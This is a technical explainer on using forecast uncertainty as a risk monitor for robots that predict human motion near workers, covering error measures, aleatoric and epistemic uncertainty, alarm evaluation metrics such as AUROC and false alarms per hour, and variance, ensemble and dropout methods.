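# Forecast uncertainty as a risk monitor for robots that predict human motion

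## What does a robot forecast about a person, and what would a risk monitor add?

Human motion forecasting predicts where a person's body will be over the next second or so from a short record of how it has just moved. Roboticists want it for machines that work close to people. Suppose a worker at a table takes parts from two bins, a robot arm fastens them to a frame, and both need to use the same part of the table. An arm that reacts only to where the worker's hand is now has to keep well clear of it or stop often. With a forecast of the reach, the controller can route the arm around where the hand is about to be, which helps as long as the forecast is right. Some forecasters also give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. A robot might use that measure while it runs to detect when the forecast is probably wrong.

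### Forecast windows and their errors

A camera system or motion-capture rig represents the worker as a skeleton, a list of joints such as wrists, elbows and shoulders, with three coordinates for each joint in every frame. The forecaster predicts a stretch of future frames from a stretch of past ones, and the two together make one forecast window. Window lengths vary between papers. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) predicts 25 frames from 50 on most of its datasets. *Human Motion Prediction via Continual Prior Compensation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicts 25 frames from only 10, or 1 s of future from 0.4 s of history at 25 frames a second. *Anticipating many futures* (Bütepage, Kjellström and Kragic, 2017) uses nine upper-body joints from a depth camera and predicts 50 frames, about 1.7 s, from the previous 50. The window moves forward with each new frame, so the robot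 at the table can have a new forecast many times a second, and neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely.

The usual measure of error is the mean per-joint position error, or MPJPE: the straight-line distance between where a joint was predicted to be and where it turned out to be, averaged over the joints. For a skeleton of J joints at a time t in the future,

MPJPE(t) = (1/J) · Σⱼ ‖p̂ⱼ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖

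where p̂ is the predicted position and p the true one. Papers report it at fixed horizons (80 ms ahead, 400 ms, 1 s) or average it over the whole predicted stretch.

The figures below come from three papers. The row for Tang and colleagues gives results for a forecaster named PGBIG, trained with their improved method. Zhang and Cui (2026) report the results for PhysMoP, which combines the body's equations of motion with a learned predictor, in *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models*. Liu, Lin and Cui (2026) introduce AINet in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*. AINet takes the past motion of both the robot and the person as input.

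| Recorded motion | Forecaster | 80–100 ms | 400 ms | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human3.6M: actors doing everyday actions, no robot | PGBIG, improved training | 9.1 mm | 56.6 mm | 109.2 mm |
| Human3.6M | PhysMoP | 2.1 mm | 43.8 mm | 103.9 mm |
| CoMaD: kitchen tasks beside a robot arm, upper body only | AINet | 5.5 mm | 20.9 mm | 46.7 mm |
| CHICO: assembly-line work beside a robot arm | AINet | 13.1 mm | 45.8 mm | 78.7 mm |
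| HARPER: people walking around and touching a four-legged robot | AINet | 4.9 mm | 29.3 mm | 100.1 mm |

Error grows with the horizon in every row. Part of the reason is that the person has more time to do something else. Tang and colleagues note that the space of possible far futures is large, and they found that training a model on far frames even worsens its near predictions. Another part is that a forecaster that feeds each prediction into the next also carries its mistakes forward. PhysMoP's physics component does this, and its error on its own grows from 2.1 mm at 80 ms to 148.2 mm at 1 s. The learned component, which predicts the whole future at once, has an error of 103.3 mm at 1 s.

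Better models have reduced short-term error much more than long-term error. Zhang and Cui show that the 80 ms error on Human3.6M falls from 9.6 mm with siMLPe, a simple and widely used forecaster, to 2.1 mm with PhysMoP, but the 1 s error falls only from 109.4 to 103.9 mm. As a baseline, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) lists the error from repeating the last observed pose as 23.8 mm at 80 ms and 88.2 mm at 400 ms, compared with 57.3 mm for siMLPe at 400 ms.

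A robot would probably do worse than these numbers all suggest. The PhysMoP results use motion-capture histories, but Zhang and Cui point out that a robot has only its own estimate of the pose. *Scriboora* (2025) found that one forecaster's error on Human3.6M rose from 143 to 165 mm when its input joints came from a real detector, which was itself off by 63 mm on average. The Human3.6M rows in the table also cover only errors in pose, leaving out the movement of the body as a whole. Liu and colleagues keep the room's coordinates, which is closer to what an arm at a table needs, but they tested on only four operators for CHICO and five for HARPER.

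### Why a good average is little comfort

The 46 mm error at 0.4 s is an average over many windows, and not much happens in most stretches of recorded motion, so it may not show whether a forecast is good enough to plan around. In *DriveMotion* (2026), a benchmark of drivers' body movements, repeating the last pose gives an error of 10.2 at four seconds on the benchmark's scale, and the best learned model gets 9.0. On the quieter half of the windows, every model ties with repeating the last pose. Even the best model catches only a small fraction of upcoming large head movements, which are the ones a monitoring system would need to anticipate.

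The average also covers very different kinds of movement. AINet's average error at 1 s on HARPER is 100 mm, but it is 40 mm for a person who circles the robot and avoids it, and 209 mm for a person who walks and crashes into it backwards. These last two figures are still averages within an action, so the error on a single window can be much higher. Liu and colleagues name abrupt transitions as a remaining weakness of their model. To estimate how large the errors on the hardest cases can be, one has to turn to driving, where models forecast the paths of road users rather than the movement of their bodies. In *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025), a standard predictor has an average error of 0.374 and an error of 7.38 on its hardest 1% of cases, about twenty times as much. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for body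 movement, but there too some cases are much worse than the average.

Averaging over joints also hides large errors in a few of them. Suppose the forecast has the worker's hand going to the left bin, but it goes to the right one. The wrist is 30 cm from its predicted position and the elbow 15 cm, while the other 13 joints of a CHICO skeleton are exactly where predicted. The MPJPE for that window is (300 + 150)/15 = 30 mm, which is lower than the average on that dataset at 0.4 s, even though the arm is moving into space that the forecast showed as empty.

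It therefore helps to define a bad forecast in advance. A high-error window has an error above a chosen limit, such as a fixed distance or the cut-off for the worst tenth of windows. As the example shows, the choice of error measure (all joints, or only the wrist nearest the robot) matters at least as much as the choice of limit.

### Two reasons to doubt a forecast

Spread means how widely a forecaster's predictions scatter. It can be a variance for each joint, the disagreement between several models, or the scatter of many futures sampled from one model. A large spread can be appropriate in two different situations at the table.

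In the first, the worker's hand has just lifted off the table and could go to the left bin or the right. Both reaches begin with the same movement, so even ten times as much training data would not show which one is coming. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the part that remains because the person could do several things. It depends on what the robot has observed so far, and it often shrinks quickly as the reach unfolds. Bütepage and colleagues recorded ten reaches to each of four targets 25–30 cm apart. Their forecasts identified the correct target 89% of the time a fifth of the way through the movement, and 99% of the time by 43% of the way through. Accuracy depends heavily on how the person moves. In a smaller test with five recordings of each kind of reach, the rate for one target after a fifth of the movement was 74% when the person reached in a way that made the goal plain, but 18% when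 they reached straight for it, as workers at a table mostly do.

In the second situation, the worker drops a part and twists sideways under the table to get it, and the training data contain nothing like this motion. A bystander might find the next half-second obvious, but the forecaster has to extrapolate from different movements. Its uncertainty is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of similar training data and that more such data would reduce it. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution.

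The distinction has an exact form. If W stands for the forecaster's weights, treated as uncertain, x for the observed frames and y for a future joint coordinate, then the law of total variance gives

Var(y | x) = E_W[ Var(y | x, W) ] + Var_W( E[y | x, W] )

The first term is the scatter that each version of the model predicts, averaged over versions, and it represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between versions about the mean forecast, and it represents epistemic uncertainty. There are several competing methods for computing these terms quickly enough for a robot. The split depends on the model being roughly right, since a badly trained forecaster can misjudge the first term as easily as the second.

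### From spread to alarm

A risk monitor uses such a number to decide when the robot should behave more safely. It computes a score for each window as it arrives and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The robot then switches to a safer behaviour, called the fallback. At the shared table, the score might be the spread of the predicted wrist position, and the fallback might be to slow or stop the arm.

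*Probabilistic Human Motion Prediction via A Bayesian Neural Network* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example of a complete risk monitor. Its score is the epistemic variance, estimated by running the network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off. The threshold is the 95th percentile of that score over the dataset, and the fallback is to refuse to predict. They trained the model only on walking from Human3.6M, then tested it on other actions. The monitor rejected 4.8% of new walking windows, 68% of the eating windows (some of which involve walking) and all of the sitting-down windows. Refusing was clearly right for sitting down, where the forecasts were off by 166 mm at 400 ms, compared with 68 mm for assuming that the person would freeze.

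That is encouraging, but the test was easy because whole categories of movement were missing from the training data. When Xu and colleagues trained and tested on all 15 actions, the monitor dropped 4.3% of the windows, roughly what a 95th-percentile threshold would drop anyway, and the error at 400 ms on the remaining windows fell from 57 to 55 mm. For eating, the error was 48 mm on the accepted third of the windows and 86 mm on the full set, perhaps because the accepted windows were the ones in which people moved in familiar ways. Selecting those windows would be a success for the monitor, but it would not show that the forecaster beats the frozen pose, which had an error of 53 mm on the full set and might have had a lower error on the accepted windows.

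Later proposals keep the same three parts but implement them differently. Hossain and colleagues compute an epistemic scale in a single run of the network and suggest using it as a "lightweight risk monitor". The system would switch to a conservative fallback on high-scoring windows, but without a formal guarantee. Zhang and Cui propose using the two kinds of uncertainty for different purposes. The aleatoric term would set how heavily a filter smooths each noisy frame, and a high epistemic term would make the system drop the physics component and rely on the learned one. Their fallback therefore changes how the system forecasts rather than how the robot moves. They have specified this design but not yet tested it.

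A planner can also use the spread without any alarm, by taking the whole cloud of predicted positions into account at every step and steering the robot further from the wide parts. In a separate demonstration, Xu and colleagues include the predicted uncertainty in the objective that shapes the robot's path, and the path then bends around the person. Bütepage and colleagues had the same use in mind for their sampled futures. One robot can use both approaches, but the planner relies on the forecast at all times and only adjusts its margins, whereas a monitor is meant to identify the windows in which the forecast, even with margins, should not guide the robot at all. Much of this work also does not get as far as moving a robot. *PrediFlow* (2025), a real-time forecaster for people and robots disassembling products together, does not yet feed its predictions into the robot's planning.

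### Can the spread stand in for the error?

A monitor would be trivial if the robot knew the error of each forecast when it made it, but the cameras only show where the hand went a second later, after the arm has moved. The spread is available at the moment of prediction, so the central question is whether it can stand in for the error. An alarm may only need ranking, which means that windows with a larger spread have larger errors. A safety distance based on the spread would also need calibration, which means that the spread is the right size.

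Results from a related task, estimating a person's current pose, are somewhat encouraging. Zhang and Cui report that one such estimator had an average error of 70.3 mm on the Human3.6M images with the highest epistemic uncertainty, against 55.9 mm over all images. The difference is real but modest as a basis for an alarm.

The worker with two bins shows why the match cannot be perfect. Suppose the forecaster puts equal weight on left and right, and the robot plans on left. The spread is wide, as it should be. Half the time the worker goes left and the error is close to zero. The other half, the hand ends up 25–30 cm away, but the score is the same. An alarm would be reasonable, but half of these alarms would look false afterwards. A wrong forecast with a narrow spread is more worrying. If the workers in the training data nearly always went left from that starting position, the forecaster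 may predict left with a narrow spread, and no threshold on the spread will raise the alarm when someone goes right.

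## How do you measure whether a monitor finds the bad forecasts?

Researchers can check a monitor against recorded motion. They run the forecaster over the recording, save the score for each window, and calculate the forecast's error from where the joints actually went. They must also choose an error limit, an alarm threshold τ, and a summary statistic, and each choice can make the same monitor look good or poor.

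### What counts as a high-error window

One option is to count the tenth of windows with the largest errors as bad forecasts. This always leaves enough bad cases to count, but the standard is relative, so if a new forecaster halves every error, a tenth of its windows still count as bad. A fixed error threshold avoids this and can correspond to a physical distance, such as the gap the arm keeps from the worker's hand, but the choice of distance is hard to justify.

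Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, use drone recordings to forecast the paths of pedestrians 2.4 s ahead at one intersection in Aachen, Germany. They count errors above 1 m, a limit they call a "study-defined practical tolerance" that nobody has validated as a boundary between safe and unsafe predictions. The number of high-error windows also depends on which error they compare with that limit. Of the 59,095 test windows, their final model has 107 (0.18%) in which the error averaged over the path exceeds 1 m, and 5,655 (9.6%) in which the error at the last predicted moment does.

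For a whole-body forecast, you also have to choose which joints' errors to count. In the earlier example of the misjudged reach, the window passes a 100 mm limit on its average error across joints (30 mm) but fails on the wrist error (300 mm). For a robot arm at a shared table, the largest error among the joints within its reach is probably the better measure, because the arm can hit a person's hand even if the forecast was accurate for the feet.

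The direction of the error can also matter. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a driving planner's predicted path with the path an expert drove. Three seconds ahead, the prediction is off by more than 1 m along the direction of travel in 79.2% of frames, but by more than 1 m sideways in only 31.5%. Errors along the direction of travel are mostly errors of speed and timing. At the table, a similar error would be a hand that takes the predicted route but arrives late. This is harmless if the arm stays clear of the whole route, but dangerous if the arm is supposed to cross just after the hand has passed.

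### Ranking is separate from calibration

Suppose that two scores each give an expected error for the same four windows:

| Window | True error | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mm | 4 mm | 90 mm |
| 2 | 50 mm | 10 mm | 90 mm |
| 3 | 100 mm | 20 mm | 90 mm |
| 4 | 190 mm | 38 mm | 90 mm |

Score A ranks the windows perfectly, but its values are five times too small. It would work well for an alarm, because a 30 mm threshold picks out window 4. It would be dangerous as a safety distance, because an arm that kept 38 mm away from the predicted hand position in window 4 would need another 152 mm to cover the error. Score B has the right size on average but is useless for an alarm, because no threshold separates the windows. Prediction intervals can have the same problem as score B. If all the intervals have the same width and contain 95% of the errors, their coverage is exactly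 right for 95% intervals, but they don't show which windows have bad forecasts.

Multiplying score A by five would correct it only because every window needs the same factor. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a harder case, a learned model of a legged robot's own movement (one robot, one gait, flat ground). The score was the disagreement between several versions of the model. It ranked the errors well, but its size was wrong at every horizon, even a single step ahead. Rescaling it separately for each horizon corrected the one-sigma intervals, which should contain about 68% of outcomes if errors follow a bell curve, but not the two-sigma intervals, which should contain about 95%. A rescaled score that fits ordinary errors can therefore still be wrong for the larger errors that a safety distance has to cover.

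### One thousand windows

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate are standard measures of ranking. Suppose 100 of 1,000 windows are bad, meaning high-error, and the monitor flags 100 windows, of which 30 are bad. Recall is the share of bad windows that the monitor flags, 30/100 = 30%. Precision is the share of flagged windows that are bad, also 30/100 = 30%. The two are equal here only because the number of flagged windows equals the number of bad ones. The false-positive rate is the share of good windows that the monitor flags, 70/900 = 7.8%.

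The table compares this monitor with two trivial ones. The last column shows how this monitor would perform with the same recall and false-positive rate if only 10 of the 1,000 windows were bad.

| Measure | The monitor | 100 flags at random | No flags | The monitor, with 10 bad windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Precision | 30% | 10% | – | 4% |
| False-positive rate | 7.8% | 10% | 0% | 7.8% |
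| Accuracy | 86% | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61% | 50% | 50% | 61% |

The monitor does three times as well as random flagging, so its score contains some information about the error. But it misses 70 of the 100 bad windows, and in those the robot would keep relying on a wrong forecast. Whether 30% recall is useful depends on what else protects the worker. If the arm already keeps a safe distance without the forecast, the flags add extra protection. The misses matter much more if the arm moves closer to the worker when the monitor raises no flag.

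Accuracy, the share of all windows that the monitor classifies correctly, is nearly worthless here because a monitor that never flags anything gets 90%. *ReAP* (2026), which monitors robots for failures in their own tasks, instead uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases that raise an alarm and the share of good cases that do not. A monitor that never flags anything gets 50% on this measure.

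The last column shows that precision measured on a dataset may not hold in a workplace. Precision falls from 30% to 4% with the same monitor because there are far more good windows for each bad one. If a study defines the worst tenth of windows as high-error, its precision applies where one window in ten is bad, but in a factory where a bad window is one whose error exceeds a fixed distance, the rate may be one in a hundred.

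### Measures that cover every threshold

Lowering τ raises recall and usually lowers precision, so a single pair of precision and recall values describes the monitor at only one value of τ. Two common measures summarise performance across all values of τ.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as τ varies. The area under it (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad window has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC does not depend on how common bad windows are, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets but also means it can be high when bad windows are rare and nearly every alarm is false.

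The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the average precision over all levels of recall. A useless score has an AUPRC equal to the share of windows that are bad, which is 0.1 if a tenth are bad and 0.01 if a hundredth are. Whether an AUPRC of 0.3 is good depends on that share, so a paper should always report both.

Both areas treat every high-error window alike. If the limit is 100 mm, missing an error of 101 mm counts as much as missing one of 500 mm. Some other measures use the size of the errors instead of a limit. The simplest, the error ratio by decile, sorts the windows by score, cuts them into tenths, and divides the average error of each tenth by the average over all windows. A useless score gives a ratio of about 1 in every tenth. Hossain and colleagues report a ratio of 1.79 for the top tenth with SPARC on Human3.6M. Whether a ratio is good depends on how uneven the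 errors are. A ratio of 2 for the top tenth is nearly perfect if the tenth of windows with the largest errors has 2.2 times the average error, but mediocre if it has five times the average.

A sparsification curve makes that comparison with the best possible ranking explicit. Remove the most uncertain windows bit by bit and plot the average error of those that remain. Call this S(f) after removing a share f of the windows, and call S*(f) the same quantity when one removes the windows with the largest true errors first. The area under the sparsification error, or AUSE, is the area between the two curves, here divided by the average error over all windows:

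AUSE = (1/S(0)) · ∫₀¹ [S(f) − S*(f)] df

In the four-window example, the window with the highest score A also has the largest error, and removing it lowers the average error from 90 mm to 57 mm. Score A has an AUSE of zero because it ranks the windows in the same order as their errors, even though every value is wrong by a factor of five. Score B doesn't rank the windows, so removing any number of them leaves the error at 90 mm on average.

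Ma, Li and Liang (2026), in *Gaussian-Mixture Latent Flow for Stochastic 3D Human Motion Prediction*, use a related measure for forecasts of body motion. Their model generates many possible futures and computes a probability for each. They sort the predictions once by probability and once by true error, add up the differences between the two lists of errors, and divide by the total error. Lower scores are better. On Human3.6M their model scores 0.096, compared with 0.129 and 0.109 for two earlier forecasters, Motron and ProbHMI. On AMASS, another large motion-capture collection, ProbHMI does slightly better (0.076 against 0.083).

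These numbers are less informative about a monitor than they look. Ma and colleagues appear to rank the sampled futures rather than the windows, which helps a robot choose between futures but not decide when to distrust all of them. The measure also has no fixed value for a useless ranking. If all the predictions had nearly the same error, any order would score close to zero. A score for randomly ordered predictions would show how much better than chance the model's 0.096 is.

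### From flagged windows to alarms

A robot that makes 25 forecasts a second goes through 1,000 windows in 40 seconds, so the 70 false flags in the worked example become 6,300 an hour. The score changes little from one window to the next, so flags come in runs, and each run counts as one alarm. If a typical run lasts two seconds, or 50 windows, there are about 126 false alarms an hour, or roughly one every half a minute. If it lasts half a second, there are about 500. At either rate, a robot that stopped for each alarm would probably be useless as a partner. False alarms per hour is therefore a more useful figure than the false-positive rate, provided that the paper also gives its rule for merging neighbouring flags into one alarm.

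The same clustering weakens the evidence for the monitor. With 50 observed frames and 25 predicted ones, two neighbouring windows share 74 of their 75 frames. A single misjudged reach can easily produce 25 bad windows in a row, so the 100 bad windows in the example may come from only four reaches. The 30 windows that the monitor caught could be one whole reach and a little of another, or the first few windows of each of the four. The second result would be far more valuable, but recall is the same for both. Four reaches are also a small sample, and any margin of error that treats the windows as 100 independent trials will be far too narrow.

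Avineri and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale. Their 4 s windows start 0.2 s apart. They held out a fifth of the site's 2,099 recorded pedestrian tracks, so the 59,095 test windows come from about 420 tracks at most. The 107 windows with an average error above 1 m could come from a handful of people. They did at least divide the tracks into training and test sets before cutting them into windows. Shuffling the windows before the split puts near-copies of the test windows in the training data, which makes both the forecaster and the monitor look better than they are.

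An alarm also has to come early enough. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the event it is meant to warn of. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, give an example of how to measure it, although their monitor tracks a robot's own actions and not a person's. LM-X is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and outputs a variance for each planned movement. They tested it in two ways on seven tasks with real robots, such as folding a shirt and inserting batteries.

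In the ranking test, a short stretch of planned movement is high-error if its error is above the 90th percentile of errors in separate validation data. The average AUPRC is 0.59, while an uninformative score would get about 0.1 if the test data resemble the validation data. AUPRC ranges from 0.47 for folding to 0.68 for a precise insertion.

For the alarm test, the score is the change in variance from one step to the next:

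Gₜ = Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁

where Uₜ is the average variance at step t. An alarm needs three threshold crossings in a row, which filters out single spikes at the cost of a short delay. They choose the threshold on runs in which the robot succeeded, so that 10% of those runs contain a false alarm. Only then do they measure the lead time on recorded failures, from the first sustained alarm to the moment when an annotator marks the start of the failure. The average is 1.54 s, compared with 0.93 s for the same model without its large-scale pretraining.

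The two lead times are comparable because the false-alarm rate is fixed first. Any monitor can warn earlier if it is allowed to warn more often. But the AUPRC describes the level of the variance, while the alarm uses its change, so the good ranking doesn't show that the alarm works well. Each task also has only ten recorded failures, and Lou and colleagues say that their results do not guarantee transfer to new tasks. A false-alarm rate per run also doesn't show how often people would experience false alarms. If a run takes 30 seconds and the robot repeats it all day, a false alarm in 10% of runs means 12 an hour. The average lead time should be reported with the share of missed failures, because the average leaves those failures out. To account for them, *ReAP* also reports a time-weighted accuracy, which rewards early warnings and penalizes missed failures and false alarms.

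Using this protocol for human motion would require an event to replace the robot's failure. That event could be the worker's hand entering space that the arm was about to use and that the forecast had shown as empty.

### Is the score better than a speedometer?

People who are moving fast are harder to predict than people who are standing still, so a score can rank windows quite well just by detecting movement. Suppose the worker is moving in half of the 1,000 windows, and those 500 include 95 of the 100 bad windows. A score that is 1 when the worker moves and 0 otherwise has a respectable AUROC of 0.75, but it cannot distinguish the 95 bad forecasts from the 405 good ones among the moving windows. A robot using this score would slow down whenever anyone moved, which it could do without forecast uncertainty.

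*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* reports a similar case. The learned monitor used the internal features of the planner's neural network, but a simpler baseline without them had a higher AUROC, and adding the features to the baseline made it worse. For errors in the predicted path, the high AUROCs over all driving came largely from distinguishing turns from straight stretches. Within turns or straight stretches alone, the monitors were much less reliable at identifying failures.

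The remedy is to compare every uncertainty score with quantities the robot already has. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports that, for its legged robot, disagreement between models ranked errors better than the forecast horizon did. Disagreement also beat the size of the predicted movement over short stretches, but the results over whole trajectories were too uncertain to show which was better. For a person at a table, the obvious baselines are the wrist's current speed, its predicted travel distance, and the horizon. It also helps to compute the AUROC separately for windows with similar speeds. If it falls to about 0.5 there, the uncertainty adds nothing to the speed, and a speed threshold would take less compute and be easier to check.

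## How does a forecaster produce a number for its own uncertainty, and does the number track error?

Most forecasters output only positions. To get an uncertainty score, designers add a second output, run the network several times, sample many futures, or have another network assess the forecast. These methods differ in how much computation they need, which kind of uncertainty they capture, and what evidence supports them. Researchers have mostly tested whether modelling uncertainty makes forecasts more accurate, or whether the score can be used to pick the best of several sampled futures or to recognise unfamiliar actions. An alarm instead requires that windows with higher scores have larger errors.

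### Ranking windows and ranking samples

A forecaster that samples several futures can score each future separately or score the window as a whole. Suppose it samples three futures in each of two windows:

| Window | Sampled future | Probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand resting on the table | A | 60% | 5 mm |
| | B | 30% | 8 mm |
| | C | 10% | 12 mm |
| Worker twisting under the table | A | 60% | 210 mm |
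| | B | 30% | 250 mm |
| | C | 10% | 300 mm |

In both windows the more probable futures have smaller errors, so the probabilities rank the samples perfectly. That helps a planner choose which future to plan around, but it doesn't help a monitor, because the probabilities are the same in both windows and no threshold on them separates the good forecast from the bad one. The monitor needs one number per window that is higher for the worker under the table. The distance between the sampled futures might work, unless all three lie close together in the wrong place.

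### A variance for every joint

The method that needs the least compute gives the network a second output. For each coordinate of each joint, the network predicts a mean μ, which serves as the forecast, and a variance s. Ding (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware Human Motion Prediction*, did this with two existing forecasters by changing only their final layer, so the uncertainty score needs one run of the network.

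The difficulty is that training data contain no correct answers for the variance. The network has to learn it indirectly, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that its Gaussian (bell curve) assigns to the true coordinate x:

L = ½ log s + (x − μ)² / (2s) + constant

Suppose the forecast misses by 100 mm. With a standard deviation of 10 mm, the loss without the constant is 52.3, because the second term is large when the miss is large and the variance is small. With a standard deviation of 1,000 mm, the loss is 6.9, because the first term grows with the variance. The minimum is 5.1, at a standard deviation of 100 mm. In general, setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = (x − μ)², so the network learns to predict large variances where residuals are large.

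The residual isn't available to the network at runtime, so the network gives similar variances to windows that look alike. The best shared value is the average squared residual of those windows in training. If half the training reaches go left and half go right for the worker with two bins 300 mm apart, the best mean is halfway between the bins. Every reach ends 150 mm from that point, so the network should learn a standard deviation of 150 mm. That value is sensible for an alarm, but the forecast position is much less sensible because the hand never goes there. A planner would need a distribution with two peaks.

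The predicted variance reflects aleatoric uncertainty as far as the training data show it. If a worker twists under the table and no training window looked like this, the loss never constrained the variance for that motion, so it could be large or small.

The loss also affects the forecast itself. Each example pulls on the mean in proportion to (μ − x)/s, so windows with a large variance count for less in training. Ding deliberately strengthens this effect by adding a term that multiplies each joint's position error by its variance to the power −0.2. A joint with 100 times the variance of another gets about 40% as much weight. Ding treats such examples as noise, but some may be the abrupt movements that matter most near a robot, and a forecaster that learns less from them may predict them worse. The network can also reduce the added term by raising the variance, so the variances may come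 out too large unless training treats these weights as constants.

Ding's benchmark tables compare position errors. On Human3.6M, one forecaster's average error fell from 61.3 to 60.2 mm at 400 ms and from 114.3 to 111.8 mm at 1 s. The results were more mixed on another motion-capture collection, where the other forecaster's 1 s error for people directing traffic rose from 105.9 to 132.0 mm. These comparisons do not rank windows or samples by variance.

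Training with a variance term can improve accuracy even when the variance is uninformative. In *Toward Reliable Human Pose Forecasting with Uncertainty*, Saadatnejad, Mirmohammadi and colleagues (2023) used a similar loss, e⁻ᵘ · ‖error‖ + u, but their u depends only on the joint and on how far ahead the frame lies, so it is the same for every motion. The best eᵘ is the average error of that joint at that horizon. Learning all 550 values separately made training unstable, so they fitted a smooth curve with five parameters for each of the 22 joints. On Human3.6M, the error of the STS-GCN forecaster fell from 17.7 to 13.2 mm at 80 ms and from 117.0 to 115.7 mm at 1 s.

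That short-term gain of 25% is much larger than Ding's. The loss helps because it concentrates training on the near frames, where there is more to learn. The uncertainty grows with the horizon and is larger for joints far from the centre of the body, but it is the same for every window, so no threshold on it could identify one reach as riskier than another.

Later work has tested variances more directly than these two older papers did. Lou and colleagues found that the variances from LM-X ranked errors in a robot's own planned movements far better than chance. Hossain and colleagues tested SPARC, which also uses the geometry of the network's last layer, on forecasts of people's motion.

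### Several networks, or one network run several times

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks should learn nearly the same thing where training data are plentiful, but they may extrapolate differently where data are missing. Their disagreement is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout, the method in Xu and colleagues' monitor, gets a similar effect from one network by running it several times with random parts switched off. It uses the spread of the outputs in place of disagreement between networks. Training takes no longer than usual, but each extra run adds time to the forecast.

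With M models that each predict a mean μₘ and a variance sₘ, the aleatoric part of the total variance is the mean of the variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means:

Total variance = (1/M) Σ sₘ + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. Suppose three models predict the wrist's position along the width of the table, with the left bin at −150 mm and the right bin at +150 mm:

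| Situation | Three means (mm) | Standard deviation in each model | Mean of the variances (mm²) | Variance of the means (mm²) | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar reach to the right | 148, 150, 152 | 20 mm | 400 | 3 | 20 mm |
| Hand could go left or right | −10, 0, 10 | 150 mm | 22,500 | 67 | 150 mm |
| Twist to pick up a dropped part | −100, 20, 200 | 30 mm | 900 | 15,200 | 127 mm |

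The ambiguous reach and the dropped part have similar total spreads for different reasons. A monitor that used only the variance of the means would miss the ambiguous reach, and one that used only the mean of the variances would barely react to the dropped part. An alarm for bad forecasts in general should probably use both measures.

Three models give a rough estimate of the disagreement. If their predictions for one coordinate are like draws from a normal distribution, the computed variance of the means will be less than a tenth of the true value in about one window in seven. Averaging over joints reduces this noise, but less than it would if the joints of an arm moved independently.

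In 2024, Eltouny, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DE-TGN*, applied ensembles to human motion, for what they believed was the first time. They trained three networks with the same design and different starting weights, averaged their outputs to get the forecast, and used dropout to get more samples. Around each joint they placed an ellipsoid, computed from the mean μ and covariance Σ of the sampled positions. A point p lies inside it if

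(p − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − μ) ≤ c

where c comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. For 95% confidence c is 7.8, so the surface lies 2.8 standard deviations from the centre. They built similar boundaries along the limbs and proposed that robots treat the whole shape as a danger zone.

The networks in DE-TGN predict positions without variances, so the scatter measures only how much their predictions differ. If three such networks minimise squared error on the worker's ambiguous reach, all of them should predict a hand position halfway between the bins. The ellipsoid could then be small and contain neither bin.

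Eltouny and colleagues used Human3.6M and two recordings of people working that were made with robots in mind. In the more relevant recording, a worker collects screws while a robot arm moves in the same space. They used a tenth of its 463 sequences for testing. The average error across six points on the worker's arm was 7.2 mm for 1 s forecasts and 16.6 mm for 2 s forecasts. They did not test cases where the sensors lose track of the person or where something blocks the view.

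Eltouny and colleagues' Human3.6M errors need more caution. The 2 s version of DE-TGN has an average error of 17.1 mm at 320 ms and 18.0 mm at 1 s, while good forecasters from 2026 are still off by more than 100 mm at 1 s. The error also hardly grows between 320 ms and 1 s, which is odd given how much a person can do in that time. The paper doesn't explain why its errors are so low, and a difference in data processing seems more likely than a sixfold improvement that nobody has matched since.

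Averaging three networks reduced the error of the 1 s forecasts to 10.6 mm, from between 12.7 and 13.9 mm for single networks. In a separate experiment with 2 s forecasts, the average distance between samples, summed over the whole skeleton, was 1,395 mm for the ensemble with dropout and 1,210 to 1,258 mm for single networks with dropout. Adding two networks to a single network with dropout therefore increased the scatter by only 11–15%. The paper doesn't report whether windows with larger ellipsoids had larger errors, or how often the true joint position lay inside the ellipsoid.

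Saadatnejad and colleagues trained their own forecaster, ST-Trans, five times and found that the resulting forecasts were 24.2 mm apart on average. On Human3.6M, ST-Trans is off by 63 mm at 400 ms and 112 mm at 1 s. If the errors were independent across trainings, two forecasts would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the truth. They are much closer together than that, so most of the error must be common to all five. The disagreement could still rank windows by error, but its raw size would be a poor safety distance.

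The disagreement also depends on how the forecaster is trained. Adding the loss with the joint-by-joint uncertainty reduced the disagreement by 16%, to 20.3 mm, but the error at 1 s by only 2%. An engineer who retrained the forecaster this way and kept the old alarm threshold would get fewer alarms even though the forecasts were hardly better.

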